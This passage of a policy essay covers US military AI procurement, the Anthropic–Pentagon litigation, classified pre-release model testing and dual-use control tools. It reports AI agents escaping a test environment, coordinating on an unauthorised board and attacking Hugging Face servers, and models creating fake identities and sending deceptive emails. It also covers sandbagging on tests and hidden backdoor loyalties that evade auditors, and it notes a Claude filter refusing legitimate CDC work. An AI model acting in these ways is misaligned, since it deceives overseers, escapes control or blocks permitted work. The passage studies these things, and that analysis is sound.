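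Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including companies that work only as subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. The policies also ban unlawful surveillance and using AI to censor free speech, so an agency could drop a supplier for helping with either, though agencies seem far more likely to use the rule against a company that refuses work.

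As a milder remedy, the memorandum also gives agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in the best models from several vendors. It blames earlier administrations for depending on single vendors. An armed force with three interchangeable models has much less to fear from any one supplier's terms. But switching models takes more work than switching between makers of an identical chip, because each model fails in its own way and users have to retest their systems.

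Specialists disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" with the Biden administration policy it replaced, and that the memorandum emphasised the right things about testing and controllability. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Both can be right, because the memorandum is strong on making sure a system obeys the government but has much less detail on how anyone would find out that the government was misusing it.

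### The directive on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most of them before development and again before deployment.

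The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. An any-lawful-use clause therefore worried Anthropic, because a lethal autonomous weapon can be lawful, and much of what restrains its use in the United States is a department policy that the Secretary can rewrite without Congress's approval.

The update was due on 3 September 2026, but the department does not appear to have announced one by early December. Officials may have missed the deadline or finished the work without publicity. Until they publish a new text, suppliers that agree to follow department policy on autonomous weapons cannot know what it will require in the years ahead.

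In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, but argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. The term is hard to apply when a language model helps choose targets. If Claude ranks 200 possible targets and an officer approves the top 20 in five minutes, the officer spends an average of 15 seconds on each. Although the model has done most of the selecting, the weapon is not autonomous under the directive because a person formally selected every target.

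### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth's designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it under each law in a different court. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the newer law. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic.

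| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, enacted after a 2010 review of foreign threats | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
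| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that it had lost that trust because the company criticised it in public. She also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage, since they kept negotiating after the designation and were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills.

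The judge held that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for speech and that the government should have heard Anthropic's side first. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. It could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

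In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, the law can apply to a supplier that has no bad motive. The judges said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

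Anthropic argued that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the best technical point in the government's favour. A buyer can freeze one version, but within a year that version will be well behind its rivals, and each replacement will again reflect the supplier's choices.

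The department can test a new version before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why such tests would fail. They might miss a behaviour that a supplier had deliberately hidden, since detectors in IARPA's TrojAI programme often missed hidden triggers of an unfamiliar kind. However, the same risk applies to every company that sells models, including those the department kept as suppliers.

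The majority also explained why the department did not simply cancel its contract. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, and Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over investigating every way each of them might use it. The majority rejected the free speech claim because it thought he had acted on Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. The government's position in California had been harder to reconcile with that reasoning. Its lawyers there said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and Lin inferred that signing would not have protected the company.

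Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

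Henderson seems to have the stronger argument, at least as it applies to AI. Every leading developer trains its models to decline some requests, which is "manipulating" a product to "deny" a function in the majority's sense. A definition that fits all of them does little to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and it leaves the choice to the Secretary. The majority would answer that Congress did give the Secretary that choice, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess it during a war. The same court cited "an active military conflict" when it refused in April to suspend the exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

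The two rulings are legally compatible. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower statute. Anthropic has won its case under one law but remains excluded from the department's supply chain under the other.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for the case to be reheard by the same three D.C. Circuit judges or by the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which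 is weak evidence for a forecast. There is no sign of a decision since.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's ban on Anthropic. According to the company's published account, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

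Those limits sound like Anthropic's, but the contract language OpenAI published is weaker than its summary. The weapons clause, for instance, applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later weakening Directive 3000.09 would not loosen the contract. Outsiders cannot check this without the full text.

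OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It says it provides the models only through the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. It runs its own filters, which it can update, and its employees with security clearances are involved in the work. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a message to his staff that The Information later published. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and his criticism was wrong if the filters work as OpenAI describes.

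OpenAI appears to have kept more practical power than Anthropic ever had. Anthropic insisted on two prohibitions it could not enforce, whereas OpenAI accepted the government's wording and kept a filter that might stop a request. If the government had mainly worried that a supplier could interrupt an operation, OpenAI's design should have troubled it more. The government's choice of OpenAI suggests that officials cared more about who claimed the right to decide, although they may also have trusted OpenAI not to use that power.

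Google gave the buyer more control. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the terms give Google no veto over lawful operations, and they require it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The "not intended for" wording may protect Google in a later dispute over blame, but it does not prevent those uses.

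### The commander's case

An officer who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work. If the supplier can restrict the tool, the officer also has to predict how the supplier will interpret its own policy, perhaps at night and with incomplete information. Michael's account of having to telephone Anthropic for an exception may be unfair to the company, which was offering flexibility, but no commander could run an air defence system that depended on such calls.

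The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. The institute filed the only brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. More than a dozen groups supported Anthropic, including former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

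Supplier safeguards have already blocked legitimate government work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A filter meant to stop amateurs from making biological weapons is also likely to flag researchers who study dangerous germs. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody seems to have been harmed, but a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. According to Lawfare, the government also feared that a model could contain guardrails its supplier hadn't disclosed, which users would discover only when the model refused a request.

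There is also a democratic argument against letting suppliers restrict how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Letting one supplier refuse a use for admirable reasons sets a precedent for another to refuse to help defend an ally because it has customers in the attacking country. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, the military would have to follow five lists to use a system built from five companies' products.

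### The supplier's case

A supplier knows how its model fails. Amodei told the department that his proposals reflected an understanding of "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not a wish to second-guess military expertise. Manufacturers routinely set limits of this kind. An aircraft maker specifies a maximum speed, and a pilot does not assert civilian control over the military by exceeding it. The analogy fits autonomous weapons, for which Anthropic doubted that Claude was reliable enough, but it fits mass surveillance poorly because Claude might carry that out very well.

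On surveillance, the supplier has to argue that legal limits are not enough. Much of US surveillance law dates from a time when watching everyone was impractical because agencies needed people to read what they collected. That shortage of analysts protected people in addition to the law. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records on 10 million people and an analyst needs 10 minutes to study each person. Studying them all would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 analysts. AI agents could do the same job in days, and the same law may apply to both.

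The government also interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and courts may not consider its interpretation for years. In the meantime, an outside company that can refuse to take part is a check on the government, but an unreliable one, because the company may badly want the contract and the government can punish it for refusing, as Anthropic found. Refusal also helps only while other suppliers set similar limits, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

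Both sides therefore have a sound objection to the other's preferred arrangement, and most of the conflict comes from combining the power to stop the system with the power to monitor it, which a contract could separate. The commander mainly objects to letting a company stop the system, while the supplier mainly argues that somebody outside the chain of command should know what it is doing.

### A monitor on a classified network

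In a hypothetical case, an intelligence unit has an AI agent on a Top Secret network, and the supplier has provided a monitor that scores every action for risk. An analyst asks the agent to map the contacts of a foreign arms dealer.

1. The agent finds 50 people who have been in touch with the dealer.
2. Nobody told it where to stop, so it looks up those people's contacts, and then their contacts. At 50 each, and ignoring overlaps, it reaches 2,500 people and then 125,000.
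3. Many of them are Americans with no connection to the dealer. The agent starts to build a profile of each one.
4. The monitor gives these actions a high risk score.

This could be a malfunction if the analyst never wanted the profiles, or deliberate misuse if the analyst wanted them and worded the request vaguely. The monitor cannot distinguish the two, and the right response depends on who sees the alert and what that person can do.

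| Arrangement | Who sees the alert | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor only keeps a log, as with Claude Gov | Government staff, if anyone reads the log | The unit |
| The supplier runs a filter that can block actions | The supplier's cleared staff | The supplier or the unit |
| The government runs the filter and an independent office receives copies of the alerts | The unit and the independent office | The unit, through the filter or by hand |

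If the system only keeps a log, the agent finishes the profiles before anyone reads about them. If the analyst intended the result and a sympathetic superior is responsible for the log, nobody may ever read about them. The Claude Gov monitor gave the department complete control over the product but did little to increase people's control over the model.

A supplier-run filter would stop the agent at step 3, but it would also block some legitimate work. If the network handles 200,000 actions a day and the filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, users will have 200 legitimate actions refused each day, some of them urgent. The supplier's staff would need a clearance and a need to know before they could judge whether a block was justified. Staff who found misuse could not lawfully tell the public, or even their own chief executive if that person was not cleared for the programme. They could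 go to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, or to a congressional committee, but they would be risking their employer's contract.

In the third arrangement, the filter pauses the agent, and the unit's commander can override the pause. An inspector general's office receives a record of each override along with the original alert. The commander never has to wait for a company's permission, and an analyst who wants 125,000 profiles has to leave a record with someone outside the unit. Allowing overrides weakens the safeguard, as it does with the codes for nuclear weapons, but less so if people know that somebody will ask about each override afterwards.

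NSPM-11 would permit this design on either reading of section 2(c), because no company could disable the agent, but the memorandum does not require it. An inspector general who depends on the administration's goodwill also may not be very independent. The supplier would learn about malfunctions only if the government reported them. A contract could require the agency to describe each fault to the company, with names and targets removed, so that the company could correct the next version for all its customers, including those with no classified work.

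## What changes when tests of AI models are classified?

An agency that runs an AI agent on a Top Secret network can hardly avoid secrecy. Since June 2026 the US government has also classified some tests of models that companies plan to sell to the public. The results help determine who can use a new model first.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. It deals mainly with cyberattacks, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

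1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. A model that passes a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and CISA's director.
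3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The order sets no length for this stage.

Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can legally skip all four steps.

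In practice, a large developer might not feel free to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing for the review rules, this led to the worldwide suspension of both models within 90 minutes. The government had never before used those powers to control access to an AI model. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. When the NSA began voluntary review of cryptography papers in 1981, George Davida feared that it would become compulsory, but it never did. AI developers have more reason to worry, because they have seen the government restrict access to models.

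The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part in the process, or that officials might define covered models too narrowly. The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model could be dangerous in other ways and still fall below the threshold. CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. That probably leaves the NSA with even more influence than the order gives it.

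### The withheld framework

The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, which explains how developers and the government will work together. Policymakers therefore expected to read the framework. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that it was complete but declined to describe it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

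Officials briefed leading AI companies on the framework the next day, and some of its contents reached the press. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. Companies should submit models that are almost ready to launch, since an early version may perform quite differently from the one customers get.

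The framework reportedly requires a secure environment for each model under review, with detailed records of who uses it and limits on access by the developer's employees. This could be a valuable safeguard because companies often use new models internally for weeks before release, and outsiders rarely know how carefully. But nobody outside the process can check how strict the limits are, or whether the final text still contains them.

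### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked who the trusted partners were, how officials had chosen them and which law authorised the process. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. It sued the agencies on 1 September.

The first batch of records, 132 pages from the White House science office, arrived in mid-September with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in the records except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

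Protect Democracy then narrowed its request under an agreement with the government. That did not help. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, withheld every page of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding it |
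|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the information-sharing law, confidential business information |

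The index is more informative than the 132 pages were. On 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials began telling companies which partners they had cleared, so officials were deciding who could have early access before they had finished the rules. The government says it derived the list of partners from confidential customer lists. If so, a hospital or small software firm that was not already a customer of a leading AI company may have had little chance of being chosen. The draft order was the only record the government identified on the legal basis for the process.

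The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. The White House described the framework as unclassified in August, so its position seems to have changed. Officials may have classified the document later, or it may include details of the classified threshold. The second explanation would justify blacking out a few lines, but the government withheld all seven pages. It said disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, wording that falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret.

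Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and there appears to have been none since. Congress is in much the same position as the public, since *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order does not require officials to give Congress even an unclassified summary.

### Secret rules for the government's own AI

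NSPM-11 extends secrecy to the AI systems that national security agencies use themselves. Section 3(d) called for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" by 3 September. Agencies must then align their policies with the memorandum, so a public rule about military AI could depend partly on a text the public cannot read.

Section 5(f) of the memorandum gave the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI "at appropriate classification levels". Two White House officials review the methods before publication, "where appropriate", but the memorandum does not explain when publication would be appropriate. The preceding paragraph, on basic security practices for AI, also provides for review before publication but does not include that qualification. Test methods were evidently considered more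 likely to stay secret.

### Why keep a test secret?

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them and score well from memory. Suppose a model can really solve a share *p* of the tasks and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*. Its measured score will be

*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)

A model that can solve 40 percent of the tasks and has memorised 30 percent of the answers will score 58 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent, the NSA will classify it as a covered model when it should not.

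A developer who deliberately cheated on the cyber benchmark would try to lower the score, because a high score brings a government review and a delay. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and the same threshold, and a model can solve 120 of them. A developer who had the list could train the model to fail 25 of those 120 tasks. The score would fall from 60 percent to 47.5 percent, but the model would remain almost as useful to a hacker. Keeping the list secret makes this much harder. It does not protect against a model that deliberately does badly when it detects a test, since general clues may be enough to reveal the test.

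Keeping the threshold secret prevents developers from holding a model's cyber skills just below it and raising them in an update after release. But it also leaves honest developers unable to plan. Companies told the White House they wanted to know early whether a model was likely to be covered, according to Axios.

Some test questions would be dangerous to publish even if publishing them had no effect on scores. A realistic cyber test might include an unfixed flaw in widely used software. Hickok, who opposes much of the order, accepts that a public benchmark would let adversaries work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect.

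These are good reasons to hide the questions, but most don't require classification. A testing organisation can keep its questions confidential by storing them securely and using them only on its own computers. IARPA did something similar in TrojAI, where researchers' detectors were tested on withheld models and NIST published the scores. Classification adds criminal penalties and limits access to people with clearances. Those restrictions make sense for a working attack on a power grid, but much less sense for a list of programming puzzles.

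### The nuclear classifier

The case for classifying tests is stronger for nuclear weapons, because accurate test questions could help someone build one. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's warheads, built a classifier that detects attempts to use Claude for nuclear weapons work. The system is small compared with the frontier model review, but its makers published enough about it to show where secrecy hinders the work.

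Neither side could show the other everything. The NNSA could not share classified weapons knowledge with the company, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They worked around this as follows:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs that separate weapons questions from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.
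3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated test prompts, starting from examples the NNSA had provided, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the answers were right, and Anthropic made improvements.

The final test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, so 96.2 percent of its answers were correct.

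If every error was a missed harmful prompt, anyone can work out from those figures that harmful prompts made up about 73 percent of the test, because the overall error rate (3.8 percent) is about 73 percent of the miss rate (5.2 percent). The 300 prompts would then include about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless conversations is a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of such conversations would still get through 80 of them without a mistake about 45 percent of the time. If 100,000 people asked Claude about nuclear topics and ten of them wanted to build a weapon, a classifier with that error rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten real cases. The clean result is therefore weak evidence of how much work the classifier would create in use.

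Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing them. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running when they sent Claude dangerous prompts.

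Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they cannot judge the test itself because they have seen neither the warning signs nor the prompts. They cannot tell whether the 220 harmful prompts resembled what a competent weapons designer would ask or were crude enough for a keyword search to catch. Anthropic could not fully judge this either, because it lacked the classified knowledge behind the list of warning signs. Only the NNSA could, and it had helped to build the classifier. Anthropic planned to share its approach through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so that other companies could build their own versions with the NNSA, but that would not produce an independent check.

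Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the promise that Claude won't help build a bomb both a magic trick and security theater. In her view, if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets, it has none to give away and the classifier is unnecessary. This argument may be too hasty, because a capable model could help someone assemble and apply information that is public but scattered. The NNSA's year of testing presumably produced some of the best evidence on whether such help would bring them much closer to a weapon. Anthropic's announcement did not include those results, so neither Khlaaf nor her critics can use them.

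### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside expert can notice it. In the 1980s, the NSA's evaluation centre also both wrote a standard, the Orange Book, and graded products against it, but anyone could read the Orange Book. That let critics attack the gaps in A1 proofs and the book's neglect of integrity, and European governments wrote different criteria of their own.

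Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

This would be a clear improvement, and it would not require declassifying any questions. It would make the assessors independent of the developers but not of the government, since the department that contains the NSA also pays for many of these centres. The assessors would probably catch technical errors, but they might be slower to report that the NSA had set the threshold to suit itself, for example by lowering it to get early access to more models. The NSA breaks into foreign computers, so it has an obvious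 use for a month with a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The order allows for restrictions on how the government uses the models, but any restrictions would be in the withheld framework.

Secrecy also slows down other people's safety work. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts. The two groups found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. Other developers could read both reports and check their own test environments. But Protect Democracy argues that they cannot find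 out whether the government's review tests for the same failure, or whether their fixes will pass.

A government body can publish useful results without publishing its test questions. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during cyber tests in July 2026. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails to real people. The institute admitted that it had given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters, and said it was adding better controls. Hickok cites news reports that the US administration moved the other way days after the order, asking CAISI, NIST's centre for evaluating AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

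### Small and open-weight developers

Officials explained the framework to only a handful of companies. Their competitors do not know what the review requires, how long it usually takes or how to become a trusted partner. This gives the largest developers an advantage, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A start-up that plans to launch in March cannot tell investors whether to allow an extra month for the review.

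The framework seems to leave out companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption on 5 August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption spares these companies a delay and some paperwork. But some of them worry that customers will prefer a closed model that looks government-approved, and they don't know whether they could submit their own models voluntarily.

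Exempting open-weight models is hard to defend on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter after a problem appears, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models. The best explanation for the exemption is probably that many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are unlikely to give the NSA a preview. The administration was already considering whether to include open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

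### Applying Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long had a rule for deciding what to keep secret. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret, because the enemy would eventually capture a machine or a manual. The modern version of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything but the key is known. Users can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a compromised design takes years. The encryption standards DES and AES both followed the principle.

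For a test of an AI model, the nearest thing to a key is the set of questions and answers. Most of the rest could be public:

| Part of the system | Publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | No, until they are out of use | Models could learn them, and developers could train models to fail them |
| Working attacks and weapons information | No | Dangerous in themselves |
| Kinds of skill tested, scoring rules and error rates | Yes | Experts could find mistakes without learning the answers |
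| Threshold | Probably | Developers could plan, and fresh questions would limit gaming |
| Results for each model | Yes, after release | Customers and researchers need them, although specific flaws may have to wait for a fix |
| Framework and criteria for trusted partners | Yes | Neither helps a model pass or an attacker break in |
| Names of trusted partners | Perhaps later | Attackers might target them for early access to the model |

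Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, makes a similar distinction. He told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The order roughly follows this distinction, since it classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. However, the administration has kept more secret than the order required.

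The principle is harder to apply to tests than to ciphers. A computer can generate a new 128-bit key instantly, but experts have to write new test questions. If each of 200 cyber tasks takes a specialist three days, replacing the whole set takes nearly three years of one person's work, so officials will be tempted to keep using questions that may have leaked. AI could help write new ones, but a model from the same family as the one being tested might make them too easy or too familiar.

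Publishing the design also reveals less about a test than about a cipher. Anyone with the description of AES can choose a key and attack it, but a researcher who knows only that a benchmark covers "finding flaws in network software" cannot tell whether its questions are good. It would help if cleared assessors examined the current questions, as Liu suggests, and if the NSA released old questions once it had replaced them and software makers had fixed the flaws those questions used. Researchers could then check the NSA's scores by running the old test on public models. This check would come a year or two late, but cryptographers had to wait 17 years after DES became a standard to read its design rules.

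## Can a tool for controlling AI also serve war and surveillance?

Publishing a control tool lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets people use the tool for purposes its makers would hate. Some tools are much better suited to such uses than others.

### The second use of each tool

Steering means shaping a model's behaviour through training, instructions or changes to its internal activity. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) points out that these methods work whether or not the aims are good. A developer can use the same training procedure to make a model refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of them concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

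A censor can intervene at several stages. Filtering the training data takes the resources of a large developer, but it keeps the model from learning the banned facts. Training a finished model to refuse takes fewer resources, though skilled users can often undo it. Hidden instructions and output filters take almost no resources and work at once, but they leave the banned facts in the model. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. A misuse classifier that blocks weapons advice works the same way.

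AI monitors descend from intrusion detectors that profiled human users, so monitoring has been close to surveillance from the start. An agent's log shows what its user asked for and when, so an employer who monitors its agents also collects a record of its staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company required 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it could study attacks on its safeguards. That is a sound safety reason, but the stored conversations could also interest a court or an intelligence agency. A government could also use a similar monitor to detect discontent in citizens' messages, which a keyword search would do badly.

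Some interpretability methods can change a model's internal activity as well as read it. In one common technique, a researcher runs a model on texts that show some trait, such as deception, and on similar texts that do not. At a chosen layer of the network, each text produces a long list of numbers, *h*. Subtracting the average *h* of the second group from that of the first gives a direction, *v*, that roughly represents the trait. The researcher can then use *v* in two ways:

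- **To detect the trait**, check whether *h* · *v* is unusually large while the model is working.
- **To strengthen the trait**, replace *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* is a positive number. A negative *α* weakens it.

An auditor might use this method to check a model for a hidden loyalty, meaning that the model secretly serves someone other than its operator. Someone who controls the model could use the same direction to install such a loyalty. Either use might fail, because a complicated loyalty may not correspond to a single direction. An attacker who knows which signals auditors check can also try to train the model to keep those signals looking normal.

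Robustness makes a self-driving car harder to fool with stickers and a drone harder to fool with camouflage. This could save civilians, because an enemy might otherwise trick the drone into mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle. Robustness also makes the drone better at killing its targets. In a chatbot, robustness against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) stops criminals but also makes censorship harder to evade. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian argument that jailbreaks are "freedom insurance", much like the private networks people use to get past internet blocks.

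Sandboxes and provenance records are less worrying, though an army could rehearse AI-driven cyberattacks in a sandbox, and a record of where a photograph came from could expose the person who took it.

Any tool that makes an AI system more reliable may also encourage leaders to use the system more. If a system misidentifies one target in 100 and commanders trust it so little that they use it only 1,000 times a year, it makes about ten mistakes a year. If researchers cut the error rate to one in 1,000 and commanders then use the system 50,000 times a year, it makes about 50 mistakes. The extra use might still be an improvement if tired officers would have made more mistakes in the same decisions, but it is worse if the army would not otherwise have attacked those targets.

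### One monitor, three owners

A monitor could read each step an AI agent takes and score it from 0 to 100 for how far it departs from the owner's written instructions. If the score were above 70, the agent would stop until a person approved the step.

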